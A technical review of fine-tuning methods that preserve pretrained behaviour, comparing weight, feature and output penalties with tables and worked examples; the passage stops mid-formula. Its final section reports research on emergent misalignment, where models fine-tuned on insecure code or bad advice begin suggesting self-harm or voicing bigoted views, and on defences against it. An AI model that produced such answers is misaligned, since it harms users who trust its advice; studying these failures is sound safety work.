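In Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' experiments, adversarial robustness, unlike OOD accuracy, traded off against accuracy on the new task. Methods that train few weights often had a better frontier, meaning the highest robustness reached at each level of accuracy. BitFit, which trains only the constants added in each layer, did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. The area under its frontier was more than 75% above the average of the seven methods. Compacter did better on harder datasets, such as the one of bird species, and its area was 57.5% above average on a dataset of 256 object classes.

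Limiting the weights can therefore help against attacks, even if it does nothing for new domains. But the best limit varied by dataset, and the number of trained weights didn't determine the ranking. These results also come from small pixel changes to images, so they are poor evidence about attacks on language models.

Rephrasing a question is a modest kind of shift for language models. Yang and colleagues wrote four prompt formats, trained on two and tested on the other two. They counted an old question as known only if the model had answered it correctly in all four formats. In the new formats, full fine-tuning learned 121 questions across the four datasets and forgot 1,166, while Collaborative Parameter Learning learned 127 and forgot 337.

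Much of what the model learned from full fine-tuning evidently did not carry over to new wording, but the damage to its old answers did. Selecting weights still helped after the format changed, though the gain was no longer complete. Yang and colleagues did not run LoRA in this test, and its near-tie with full fine-tuning on the original prompts gives no particular reason to expect it would have done better.

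## Penalties on internal representations and outputs

A representation penalty needs only unlabelled inputs, unlike Collaborative Parameter Learning, which needs old questions with known answers. During fine-tuning, the training program runs the unlabelled inputs through both the current model and a frozen copy of the pretrained one, and adds the squared difference between their activations to the loss.

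### What the penalty measures

Let h_θ(x) be the representation of an input x in a model with weights θ. The representation penalty is

λ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ0(x)‖²,

averaged over a set of reference inputs. These can be the fine-tuning inputs, altered copies of them, or examples from old tasks. Replacing h with the model's final output gives an output penalty.

For a single linear layer, the penalty has a simple form. Suppose fine-tuning changes the layer's matrix by ΔW and leaves its inputs x alone, so that the layer's output changes by ΔWx. The squared length of a vector v is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of vvᵀ, so

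E‖ΔWx‖² = E tr(ΔW x xᵀ ΔWᵀ) = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), with Σ = E[xxᵀ],

where E is the average over the reference inputs. Σ is their second-moment matrix, which describes how large the inputs are in each direction. The squared distance in L2-SP is tr(ΔW ΔWᵀ), the same expression without Σ. L2-SP therefore counts all input directions equally, while the representation penalty counts each direction in proportion to its size in the reference inputs. A change that acts only on a direction absent from those inputs costs nothing, however large it is.

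The earlier two-weight model shows how much depends on Σ. Its pretrained weights are (1, 1), and its training input is (2, 1) with target 4. On the shifted input (0, 1), its output should stay at 1.

| Update to the weights | Squared length | Squared output change at (2, 1) | Squared output change at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.04 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 5 | 0 | 4 |

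The first two updates both fit the training example, but L2-SP penalizes the second more because it is longer. A penalty on output changes at the shifted input, (0, 1), penalizes the first more. Training with this penalty gives (0.5, 0) at any strength, because that is the only update that fits the training example and leaves the output at (0, 1) unchanged.

A penalty on the output change at the training input is the same for the first two updates, because both raise the output there by 1. Gradient descent therefore still moves the weights along (2, 1). With a penalty of λ/2 times the squared output change, the training error is λ/(1 + λ) and the shifted error is 0.2/(1 + λ). L2-SP produces the same pairs of errors at five times the strength, so penalizing outputs instead of weights has no advantage here. In this example, the choice of reference inputs matters more than the choice between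 penalizing weights and penalizing outputs.

A linear model also provides a direct argument for using old inputs as the reference. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, consider one whose pretrained weights are optimal for the old data. Updating the weights by ΔW then raises the expected squared error on that data by exactly tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), where Σ is computed from the old inputs. Liu and colleagues' estimate of forgetting uses the same expression. In this simplified setting, a representation penalty on old inputs penalizes forgetting directly, while L2-SP penalizes only a proxy for it.

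Penalizing changes to the features on the fine-tuning inputs can still help if the model has a separate output layer (the head). In the earlier feature-distortion example, fine-tuning raised the feature's x₁ coefficient from 0.71 to 1.13 and left the head too small for x₂. A strong penalty on changes to the feature at the training inputs would keep the x₁ coefficient near 0.71. The head would then have to grow to about 1.41, which is also the right value for x₂. The penalty works here because it keeps the features nearly fixed and lets the head change. L2-SP would work just as well if it applied only to the feature weights.

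### Weights and features compared under shift

In 2023, Mukhoti and colleagues proposed LDIFS, a penalty for fine-tuning models such as CLIP. The penalty is the squared distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' features for the fine-tuning images, including features from intermediate layers.

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compares LDIFS with L2-SP on four CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. The OOD figure is an average over the four shifted versions of ImageNet used in the earlier comparison with WiSE-FT. The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, FRR-FT, which adds two output penalties.

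| Method (ID / OOD accuracy, %) | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75.6 / 72.0 | 68.3 / 59.4 | 63.3 / 49.8 | 59.8 / 43.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.3 / 67.4 | 81.3 / 54.1 | 76.2 / 45.4 | 76.2 / 41.6 |
| L2-SP | 85.6 / 70.5 | 75.5 / 62.4 | 77.6 / 47.5 | 64.4 / 42.4 |
| LDIFS | 85.2 / 73.1 | 81.4 / 60.5 | 77.3 / 50.1 | 76.4 / 41.7 |
| FRR-FT | 86.8 / 74.2 | 83.3 / 63.0 | 79.0 / 52.2 | 76.9 / 46.3 |

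On ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32, LDIFS and L2-SP had almost the same ID accuracy, but LDIFS had about 2.5 points higher OOD accuracy. This is good direct evidence for penalizing changes in features instead of weights. On the other two networks, L2-SP had higher OOD accuracy than LDIFS, but its ID accuracy was 6 and 12 points lower, probably because its penalty was much stronger there. The table includes only one penalty strength per method, so it cannot show which method has the better trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy on those networks. LDIFS barely changed either score on ResNet-50, which may mean that its penalty was too weak.

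Yuan and colleagues' satellite experiment is less favourable to both penalties. They tested the models on countries and years absent from the training data, where CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning was only 16% to 28%. L2-SP reduced OOD accuracy on all four networks, by between 3.6 and 11.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. LDIFS stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning, but it didn't improve on it in the three networks with usable figures. (For ViT-B/32, the LDIFS results repeat another method's results to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.)

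Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Subspace Redundancy of Low-Rank Adaptation*, made a more tightly controlled comparison, but of a different kind of penalty. A rank-8 LoRA update is a sum of eight rank-1 pieces, and their method, ReSoRA, penalizes overlap between them. One version applies the penalty to the pieces' weights, and the other applies the same formula to the changes the pieces make in a layer's output. Over 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each, average accuracy was 77.2% for the output version, 76.9% for the weight version and 76.5% for plain LoRA.

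This ablation provides little evidence about robustness, because the tests measured accuracy on each new task and included no distribution shift. Neither version of the penalty pulls the model towards its pretrained state, since the pieces can be very different from one another and still change the model a lot. The 0.3-point difference is also small, and the paper reports no error bars for it. The feature version took about a third longer to train than plain LoRA.

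### The function-space argument

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier methods measure change in the wrong place, and that robustness depends on the function a model computes. They define the squared distance between two functions as the average squared difference between their outputs,

‖f_θ − f_θ0‖² = E|f_θ(x) − f_θ0(x)|².

In practice, they estimate this average from a batch of inputs, so their first penalty is an output penalty of the kind defined above. Unlike LDIFS, it applies to the outputs and uses randomly altered copies of the training images as reference inputs. The altered copies replace shifted data, which is unavailable.

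Their second penalty is the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the fine-tuned model's predictions for an image and for its altered copy. This penalty pushes the model to give the same answer for both and does not use the pretrained model.

Each penalty contributed when tested separately on ViT-B/32. The first alone restored OOD accuracy to roughly the pretrained model's 49.8%, about the same as LDIFS. The second alone reached 78.6% ID and 48.5% OOD, better than L2-SP on both measures even though nothing held the model near θ0. Together they reached 52.2% OOD. FRR-FT's advantage over LDIFS on this network therefore seems to come more from adding the second penalty than from moving the first to function space. Adding the altered images and the second penalty to LDIFS would help test this.

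#### Equal-sized changes in different spaces

To test their argument more directly, Yuan and colleagues also moved the pretrained CLIP model along ten random directions in each of four spaces (weights, features, output scores and functions) and measured the accuracy of the resulting models. Moves in function space did little harm, but moves in the other three spaces could ruin the model, although they describe all the moves as equally large.

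The sizes of the changes in this test can't be compared across the four spaces, because the spaces have different units. In the main version, the researchers had to shrink the weight changes to 0.0004, while using sizes from 0.1 to 1.0 in the other three spaces, because the model was far more sensitive to changes in its weights. In a second version, they used 0.0004 in all four spaces, but the changes were still not equal.

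If an engineer multiplies all of a network's final features by 10 and divides the output layer's weights by 10, the network's predictions stay the same. But a feature change of length 1 now has a tenth of its former effect on the output, so the network would look ten times more robust to feature changes only because its features were rescaled.

The result for function space is also nearly true by definition. Distance in that space is the change in the model's outputs, so a small distance guarantees that the outputs change little, at least on inputs like those used to measure it. Random directions also differ from the directions that fine-tuning takes. A fairer comparison would be to adjust each penalty until the fine-tuned models have the same ID accuracy and then compare their OOD accuracy. The ImageNet results for ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32 come close to this for L2-SP and LDIFS, and they are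 much better evidence than the random moves.

### Does it matter which features change?

LDIFS penalizes all changes to a representation equally. If only some of these changes destroy useful knowledge, a more selective penalty should do better. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* tests this with a method called SAE-FT.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a representation from a few active features, each ideally corresponding to a recognizable concept. For CLIP ViT-B/16, it converts the 512 numbers of the final representation into 2,048 features, only 16 of which are active for any given image. The researchers train it once on the pretrained model's representations and then freeze it.

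Let Δr be the change in the representation during fine-tuning, Δs the change in the autoencoder's features, and D the matrix that turns features back into a representation. SAE-FT penalizes ‖Δr − DΔs‖², the squared size of the part of Δr that the change in features does not account for. It also penalizes any feature that is active after fine-tuning but was inactive before. To recognize a fire engine, the model can therefore strengthen the "ladder" feature and weaken "red paint" with little penalty, but it incurs a larger one if it activates features that were inactive for that image in the pretrained model.

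The paper compares this with three simpler penalties on the same final representation. L2 penalizes the squared change, and L1 penalizes the sum of its absolute values. The PCA version penalizes changes outside the 16 directions in which the pretrained representations vary most more heavily than changes within them. All the models in the table started from ViT-B/16 and were trained on ImageNet, and the OOD figure again averages the four shifted versions of ImageNet.

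| Method | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| L1 | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| L2 | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| PCA | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

The four penalties gave results within 0.3 points of each other on both measures. Nearly all the benefit came from keeping the representation close to its old values, and the paper calls SAE-FT's extra gain marginal. On four other image datasets, with no further training, L2 and SAE-FT both averaged 87.8%, slightly above CLIP before fine-tuning (86.7%) and well above ordinary fine-tuning (83.1%).

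SAE-FT was also sensitive to the design of the autoencoder. When the researchers halved or doubled either the number of features or the number active at once, without adjusting the penalty strengths, average OOD accuracy fell to between 60.7% and 62.4%. The plain L2 penalty was more accurate than that and needs no autoencoder. It made each training step only about 2% slower and used about 9% more memory, to store the frozen copy of the model. L2 is the better choice for most purposes, although SAE-FT makes it easier to inspect what fine-tuning changed.

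Ordinary fine-tuning scored 59.1% OOD in these results and 54.1% in Yuan and colleagues', although both used the same network, data and test sets. The first figure comes from an earlier paper with its own training settings. This five-point difference is as large as many of the gains either paper reports, so gains over ordinary fine-tuning are not comparable across the two papers.

### Building the limit into the weights

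A penalty trades off against the training loss, and its strength needs tuning. Two recent methods instead restrict the weight update, which makes some changes to the representations impossible.

#### VeFA

Wang and colleagues describe VeFA as adaptation in feature space. It multiplies each coordinate of a layer's input by its own trained factor, 1 + λⱼ, and keeps the layer's matrix W0 frozen. The result is the same as changing the weights to

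W = W0(I + Λ),

where Λ is a diagonal matrix containing the λⱼ, all zero at the start. VeFA is thus a restricted weight update, W0Λ, with one trained number per input coordinate.

Every output of W0Λ is a combination of W0's columns. VeFA therefore cannot add output directions that W0 lacks, which is how Wang and colleagues define intruder dimensions. They split the rise in the old loss, tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), into one part for output directions that W0 already has and another for new ones. With VeFA the second part is zero, and the first is at most

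‖Σ‖₂ · ‖W0‖² · (max |λⱼ|)²,

where ‖W0‖ is the Frobenius norm. Small factors thus guarantee little forgetting, but large ones do not.

The restriction applies to a layer's outputs, whereas Σ describes its inputs. VeFA offers no protection in the two-weight model, which has only one output and so no new output directions to exclude. The factors 1.4 and 1.2 reproduce ordinary fine-tuning exactly, and gradient descent on λ₁ and λ₂ finds them because both pretrained weights equal 1.

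VeFA nevertheless outperformed rank-2 LoRA in practice. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on each of seven image datasets, with 16 examples per class, and tested each model on the other six. On average, VeFA reached 89.5% accuracy on the new task and lost 0.1 points on the other datasets, while LoRA reached 88.3% and lost 4.5. The largest difference came from training on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, after which accuracy on the other datasets fell by 2.3 points with VeFA and 14.1 with LoRA. These experiments test retention on unrelated datasets, not robustness to shifted versions of the new task.

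VeFA learned at least as much as LoRA overall, so the result avoids the usual weakness of comparing a well-trained model with a barely trained one. But LoRA scored 84.0% on food photographs after training on them, below the 85.2% CLIP had scored without that training, so the LoRA baseline was poorly tuned for at least one dataset. VeFA also scored lower than LoRA when there was more training data. On six language tasks, RoBERTa-base averaged 85.2% with VeFA and 86.7% with LoRA.

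#### Null-Basis LoRA

Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, use old data to build a low-rank update that has almost no effect on old inputs. They start from language models that have learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning, and then fine-tune them for tool use or common-sense questions. The method has three steps:

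1. Run the model on mathematics problems and collect every input to a given layer as the rows of a matrix H.
2. Find the eigenvectors of HᵀH, set aside the leading ones that account for 99% of the total, and make the rest the columns of a matrix N.
3. Fine-tune with the update ΔW = BCNᵀ, training B and C and keeping N frozen.

If HN were exactly zero, HΔWᵀ = HNCᵀBᵀ would be zero for any B and C. The matrix Σ in the representation penalty is HᵀH up to a scaling factor, so the penalty would be zero throughout training, with no λ to tune. If the same held in every adapted layer, the whole network's outputs on the collected text would stay the same. In the two-weight model, with (0, 1) as the only reference input, N is the single column (1, 0), and fine-tuning ends at (0.5, 0).

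Real activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so HN is only close to zero. The directions in N contain up to 1% of the squared length of the old inputs, which corresponds to about 10% of their typical length. A large update can therefore still disturb the old outputs, and the method puts no limit on the update's size.

N leaves enough room for learning. Across six layers of Qwen2.5-3B, it had on average 702 of the 2,048 possible directions for the attention inputs, falling from 1,378 in the first layer to 393 in a late one. About 512 mathematics problems were enough to estimate these directions reliably in most layers.

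Fang and colleagues report that the method learned the new tasks as well as plain LoRA and kept reasoning accuracy near its original level. It also preserved accuracy on benchmarks they had not used to build H, but those benchmarks consist of mathematics and science questions that resemble the reference data. These results do not show whether protecting mathematics also preserves other behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, and the formula gives no reason to expect this where the activations differ.

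### Which measure of change predicts harm?

A good measure of change should be larger for models that have lost more of their earlier abilities. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) tests several such measures on CLIP ViT-B/32, using full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA at four learning rates with three random seeds. The outcome is retention, the percentage of CLIP's original CIFAR-100 accuracy that remains after fine-tuning on another dataset. The table shows each method at the learning rate selected using validation accuracy on the new task.

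| Fine-tuning data | New-task accuracy, full / LoRA (%) | Retention, full / LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 97.2 / 95.2 | 41.2 / 86.4 |
| Pet breeds | 88.3 / 89.9 | 21.8 / 97.7 |
| Textures | 71.8 / 71.2 | 21.4 / 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | 94.6 / 80.8 | 7.0 / 67.2 |

LoRA retained far more than full fine-tuning, even on pets and textures, where it had learned about as much. This is stronger evidence for LoRA than most of the language-model comparisons, and it conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning has the better trade-off between learning and retention. Choosing learning rates only by new-task accuracy favours LoRA on retention, but this can't explain the whole difference, because full fine-tuning on EuroSAT retained only 55.0% even at the lowest learning rate tried.

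Xia averaged the weights of fully fine-tuned EuroSAT models equally with those of the pretrained model, as in WiSE-FT. This raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8%, with 94.5% accuracy on the new task. The result is close to LoRA's, with slightly higher retention and slightly lower accuracy on the new task.

#### Three kinds of distance

Xia measured change on a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task. Relative weight change is ‖ΔW‖/‖W0‖. Embedding drift is one minus the cosine similarity between an image's final representations before and after fine-tuning. The third measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares whole sets of representations. If the rows of X and Y are the old and new representations of the same images, with their means subtracted, then

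CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

using Frobenius norms. It is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation (or reflection) and an overall change of scale.

Across the 48 main runs, on EuroSAT and pets, the rank correlation with retention was 0.96 for CKA, −0.92 for embedding drift and −0.84 for weight change. On textures and traffic signs, which Xia had set aside to check the result, the correlations were 0.95, −0.94 and −0.88. CKA had the strongest correlation and weight change the weakest both times, which fits the theory that representations matter more than weights. But the main runs cover only 16 combinations of dataset, method and learning rate, and a bootstrap test did not distinguish CKA from the other two measures. On the second pair of datasets, all three tracked retention about equally well after the first pass through the data.

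The correlations are high partly because a larger learning rate moves the weights farther, changes the representations more and causes more forgetting, so almost any measure of change will rank the runs fairly well. Cases where the measures disagree are more informative. On EuroSAT, training only the last block of layers at a high learning rate changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did at a lower one, yet retention was 83.8%, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning. Among the texture models with nearly the best accuracy, the one with the smallest weight change retained only 23.0%, while another retained 86.2%. Total weight distance can therefore be badly misleading when methods change different layers.

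CKA can also miss important changes. If fine-tuning rotated all of CLIP's image representations and left its text vectors in place, the two would no longer match, but CKA would remain 1. Embedding drift would detect the rotation.

A higher CKA doesn't always mean a more robust model. In the SAE-FT experiments, the L2 penalty gave a CKA of 1.00 with the pretrained model and WiSE-FT gave 0.83, but their OOD accuracies were nearly the same, at 64.5% and 64.4%. The L2 model's ID accuracy was also 14.5 points higher than the pretrained model's, so the whole classifier's behavior can change a lot even when CKA rounds to 1.00.

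#### KL divergence

For language models, the usual measure of output change is KL divergence. If p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible output, then

KL(p₀‖p) = Σ p₀ ln(p₀/p).

KL divergence measures changes in probabilities, not in the raw scores that produce them. With two possible outputs, raising the probability of one from 50% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.020, and raising it from 98% to 99% gives 0.004. The difference between the raw scores changes by 0.41 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, so a penalty on the squared change in that difference would be larger in the second case.

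KL divergence is also zero for any change in the representations that doesn't affect the outputs. That is reasonable for a language model that keeps its output layer. For CLIP, it could miss damage, because a new set of text vectors may depend on directions in the representation that the old set didn't use. A representation penalty also protects those directions.

Work on reinforcement learning gives some support to KL divergence as a measure of harm. Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues for the observation that reinforcement learning keeps a model's output distribution close to the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this constraint, which Fang and colleagues give as the reason it can easily overwrite reasoning ability. This fits the idea that distance between outputs matters, but it doesn't show that KL divergence predicts forgetting better than CKA or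 embedding drift. Xia's study can't settle that question because it didn't include KL divergence.

A measure that predicts damage very well may still be a poor choice for a penalty. Across ordinary runs, drift in the representations of the new task's images accompanies damage elsewhere because the same updates cause both. But a penalty on that drift can keep those representations still while others move, as happens with the update (−1, 2) in the two-weight model.

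### When the pretrained representation is poor

A penalty that preserves the pretrained model's outputs also preserves its mistakes. If the correct output at (0, 1) in the two-weight model were 1.2 instead of 1, ordinary fine-tuning would predict it exactly, while the penalty at that input would keep the prediction at 1.

The SAE-FT paper tests on two datasets where CLIP initially performs poorly. One contains wildlife camera photographs and is scored by F1, which penalizes both missed animals and false identifications, averaged over species. The other is the satellite data, scored by accuracy in the region where it is lowest.

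| Method | Wildlife, new cameras (F1) | Satellite, worst region (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| L2 | 34.7 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 38.1 | 42.8 |

The L2 penalty slightly lowered the wildlife score but raised the satellite score by 2.6 points, even though CLIP had done badly on both before fine-tuning. Poor accuracy before fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the representations are poor. CLIP's text vectors may match the class names badly even if its image features separate the classes well. Training only an output layer on the frozen features would be a better check, because it doesn't rely on the text vectors. SAE-FT's better wildlife score suggests that a selective penalty may be useful when the model has more to learn, but its scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs.

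Yuan and colleagues found that LDIFS raised F1 on new cameras from 22.3 to 34.4 with the same network, ViT-B/16, which seems to contradict the wildlife result. But their ordinary fine-tuning was unusually weak. In the SAE-FT paper, ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.6, slightly more than LDIFS did in theirs. On the larger ViT-L/14, where their ordinary fine-tuning reached 45.4, LDIFS lowered the score to 39.8 and L2-SP lowered it to 35.2.

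## Keeping language-model behaviour stable under fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how a chat model behaves on subjects absent from the new data. Much of the behaviour worth keeping, such as refusing dangerous requests and giving sound advice, comes from safety training after pretraining. For these models, θ0 means the weights after safety training.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The examples didn't mention the flaws or any wish to do harm. When asked everyday questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, cite the original rates of such responses as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

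This is emergent misalignment. Unlike most failures under distribution shift, such as a classifier trained on photographs failing on sketches, it happens because effects of fine-tuning on code carry over to everyday advice, where they are unwanted. Testing the model on more coding requests would not reveal the problem.

In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, and a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

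Estimates of how common emergent misalignment is vary widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in models with more than 200 billion weights. But Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found it in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. That model gave misaligned answers to 20–26% of general questions after training on subtly bad advice about law, medicine or security, and to 4% after training on insecure code. The training data evidently matter a great deal, and the definition of "consistent" may too.

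One explanation is that chat models already contain something like a villainous character, which training on harmful data can bring out. Drake and Eberstadt looked for it by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to another model with the same pretraining raised its rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a model trained on openly harmful data lowered the rate from 21% to 10%. The direction therefore helps cause misalignment but doesn't account for all of it.

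### Low rank does not prevent it

Turner and colleagues (2025), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers can produce emergent misalignment, in models as small as 0.5 billion weights. A low rank by itself therefore does not protect against this. Gröger and colleagues similarly changed behaviour substantially by adding a single vector per layer. A rank-1 update can also be large. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) follows earlier work in giving its single rank-1 adapter a scaling constant α of 256.

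Drake and Eberstadt found that the lowest adapter ranks can be the worst. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four ranks and collected 800 answers from each model.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, prose answers only (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

Models trained at higher ranks answered more questions with code, but misalignment also fell with rank when only prose answers were counted. In a separate comparison, full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3% misaligned answers, compared with 3.4% for rank-32 LoRA. Across three learning rates and up to three passes through the data, full fine-tuning never produced more than 1.6% misaligned answers among coherent prose answers.

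Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead brings out a harmful character already present in the model. Their measurements partly fit this explanation. With insecure code, the rank-1 update moved the model's activations towards the harmful direction (a cosine of 0.17), while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away (−0.10). But full fine-tuning on secure code moved them away by about as much, so the insecure code doesn't explain that shift.

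The rank effect is also narrow. In Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. In the 32B model, full fine-tuning avoided emergent misalignment when the training data was insecure code, but when it was bad medical advice, 22% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice.

### Could a distance penalty make it worse?

Kaczér and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model needs a smaller change to its weights, measured by norm, to become harmful in general than to become harmful in only one domain, and that the general solution was more stable. If so, a penalty on distance from θ0, such as L2-SP, could favour the general solution. This is an inference from their finding, and they are not reported to have tested it.

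A variant of the earlier two-weight model shows how this could happen. One weight affects every subject and counts double, while the other affects only medical questions, so a medical question is the input (2, 1) and any other question is (2, 0). Both weights start at zero. The bad training data set a target harmfulness of 1 on medical questions, and harmfulness on other questions should stay at 0.

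| Update to the weights | Squared length | Harm on medical questions | Harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that fits, (0.4, 0.2) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.8 |
| L2-SP with λ = 5, (0.2, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Medical weight only, (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

As before, L2-SP only shrinks the update that gradient descent would find without it, so the harm on non-medical questions remains 80% of the harm on medical questions at every penalty strength. Penalising output changes on non-medical questions would select the narrow update instead.

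Drake and Eberstadt came closest to a direct test when they added an L2-SP penalty to full fine-tuning on insecure code. They conclude that the structure of the update, not its norm, explains why full fine-tuning stays narrow on these data. This implies that a smaller norm did not turn the narrow solution into a general one, which counts against the inference. But full fine-tuning on insecure code was already safe, so fine-tuning on bad medical advice would be a more useful test of whether L2-SP reduces general harm faster than it reduces learning.

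Some evidence suggests that training less can help. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually mastered the new task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. For models available only through a provider's fine-tuning service, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. That is far more selective than the two-weight model would predict.

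By contrast, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong runs with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Both results can be right, because a task score can level off while the training loss keeps falling. A model stopped early may therefore have nearly the best score but a noticeably higher loss.

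### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues made the most useful comparison of penalties with other defences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and 32B with rank-32 LoRA on four harmful datasets, one of insecure code and three of bad legal, medical and security advice. They used 5,400 examples for each subject and held out 600.

They wanted a defence that would leave the model free to learn whatever the customer's data teach, so they counted it as a success if the model still gave harmful answers within the training subject. That sounds perverse, but those answers serve as a stand-in for unusual behaviour that a customer might legitimately want. The five defences were:

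- a KL penalty, which compares the new and original models' output probabilities on the fine-tuning examples
- LDIFS, the penalty on feature changes, applied to every fifth layer
- persona vectors, which add an "evil" direction to the activations during training and remove it afterwards
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and omits the instruction afterwards
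- mixed data, which adds harmless examples from a general instruction dataset, chosen at random or selected to counter misalignment.

The table gives results for the 7B model. The last three columns are averages over the four datasets. Mixed data made up an extra 5%.

| Method | General misalignment after medical training (%) | General misalignment (%) | Harm within the subject (%) | Incoherent general answers (%) |
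|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8 | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 20.2 | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vectors | 0.2 | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Mixed data, random | 4.4 | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Mixed data, selected | 1.5 | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty and persona vectors nearly eliminated general misalignment, but they also prevented much of the narrow learning. Mixed data prevented almost none of that learning. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of about one percentage point mean little. For example, the paper reports general misalignment of both 2.2% and 3.0% for the same KL setting on the legal data. The difference between 20% and 2% is much too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

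#### How strong was the KL penalty?

The KL penalty used only the harmful fine-tuning examples, yet it changed answers to unrelated questions. One likely reason is that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training prompts and general test prompts, as Zhang and colleagues found, so limiting the shift on the training prompts would tend to limit it on the others.

Varying the penalty's strength shows how well it separates general from narrow harm.

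| Strength λ | Code, general / narrow (%) | Medical, general / narrow (%) | Legal, general / narrow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 25.3 / 22.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 23.5 / 22.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 18.4 / 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 3.0 / 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.1 |

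On the code data, a weak penalty of 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment and left the narrow behaviour almost intact. On the medical data, the same penalty halved general misalignment without reducing the narrow behaviour, but getting general misalignment below 2% removed almost a third of the narrow behaviour. The penalty was least able to separate the two on the legal data.

Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks that require large changes. In one, they redefined arithmetic operators, starting with a first tier of difficulty that swapped the meanings of the plus and multiplication signs. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on that tier, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty at λ = 0.1 reached 0%, no better than the untrained model. Results on the harder tiers were similar. But on questions in Faroese, where the untrained model also scored 0%, the penalty did not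 reduce accuracy, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

The original model's confidence may explain the difference. The model presumably gives the usual answer to 2 + 3 with near certainty, and a KL penalty is large when fine-tuning contradicts a confident prediction. The penalty for new answers is smaller where the original model is unsure, as it may be in Faroese.

Still, the failure on arithmetic is larger than the stated strength of the penalty would suggest. Let d be the training data's distribution over the next token and p₀ the original model's. The probabilities that minimize the ordinary loss plus λ·KL(p₀‖p) are

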